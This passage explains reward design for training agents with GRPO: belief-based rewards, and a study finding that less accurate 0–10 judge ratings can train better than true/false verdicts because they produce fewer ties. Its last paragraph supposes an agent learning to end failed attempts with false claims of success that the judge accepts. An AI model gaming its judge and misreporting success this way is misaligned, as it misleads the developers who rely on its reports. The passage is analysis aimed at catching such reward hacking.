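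Auzina and colleagues also used the signal to choose questions during a game. The agent proposed eight questions, and the program simulated the reply to each and kept the question that raised bₜ most. This improved success for all three models tested, but it can't guide an agent in real use because calculating bₜ requires the secret word.

The potato task has no single answer whose probability could be used this way. The nearest equivalent is the probability that the task is complete, which TOPReward reads from a model. That probability depends on the model's assessment of the kitchen, whereas in ΔBelief-RL the developer supplies the correct word.

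### Does a more accurate judge train a better agent?

A completely accurate judge can still be useless for training. GRPO trains the agent on differences between the scores in a group, so if all eight attempts fail and the judge correctly marks each one as a failure, the agent learns nothing from that group. It would learn more from a less accurate judge that gave the best failures slightly higher scores.

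Zhang and colleagues tested this directly. They trained two small Qwen models on medical and science questions, with rewards from a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. The judge marked each criterion as true or false in one version and rated it from 0 to 10 in the other. The researchers measured the judges' accuracy by comparing their verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models.

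With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true/false verdicts in all four settings. Yet models trained on the ratings did better than models trained on the verdicts in seven of eight comparisons. The improvement averaged only 0.011 on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. With a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, models trained on ratings did better in only three of eight comparisons.

Ratings probably did better because they produce fewer ties. In every setting, they reduced the share of answers with equal scores, which gave GRPO more differences to learn from. This explanation fits the results with the two judges, because a finer scale helps only if the judge can make finer distinctions. A test of accuracy with yes/no labels can therefore miss how ties affect training.

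Accuracy still mattered in the study's other comparisons. When a judge checked all the criteria in one call instead of one at a time, its accuracy fell in seven of eight settings, and the models trained with it did better in only 6 of 16 comparisons. Asking for the verdict before the explanation generally improved both accuracy and training results. The study covers single answers rather than agents' trajectories, so it doesn't establish how strongly the accuracy of progress scores predicts their value in training.

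A judge's accuracy can also change during training without any change to the judge. Suppose its only mistake is to accept every failed attempt that ends with a false claim of success. If 2% of failures end this way at first, the judge rejects the other 98%. If training then teaches the agent to end every failed attempt with such a claim, the judge rejects none. A developer can detect this only by checking the judge again on the agent's latest attempts, using evidence that doesn't come from the judge.
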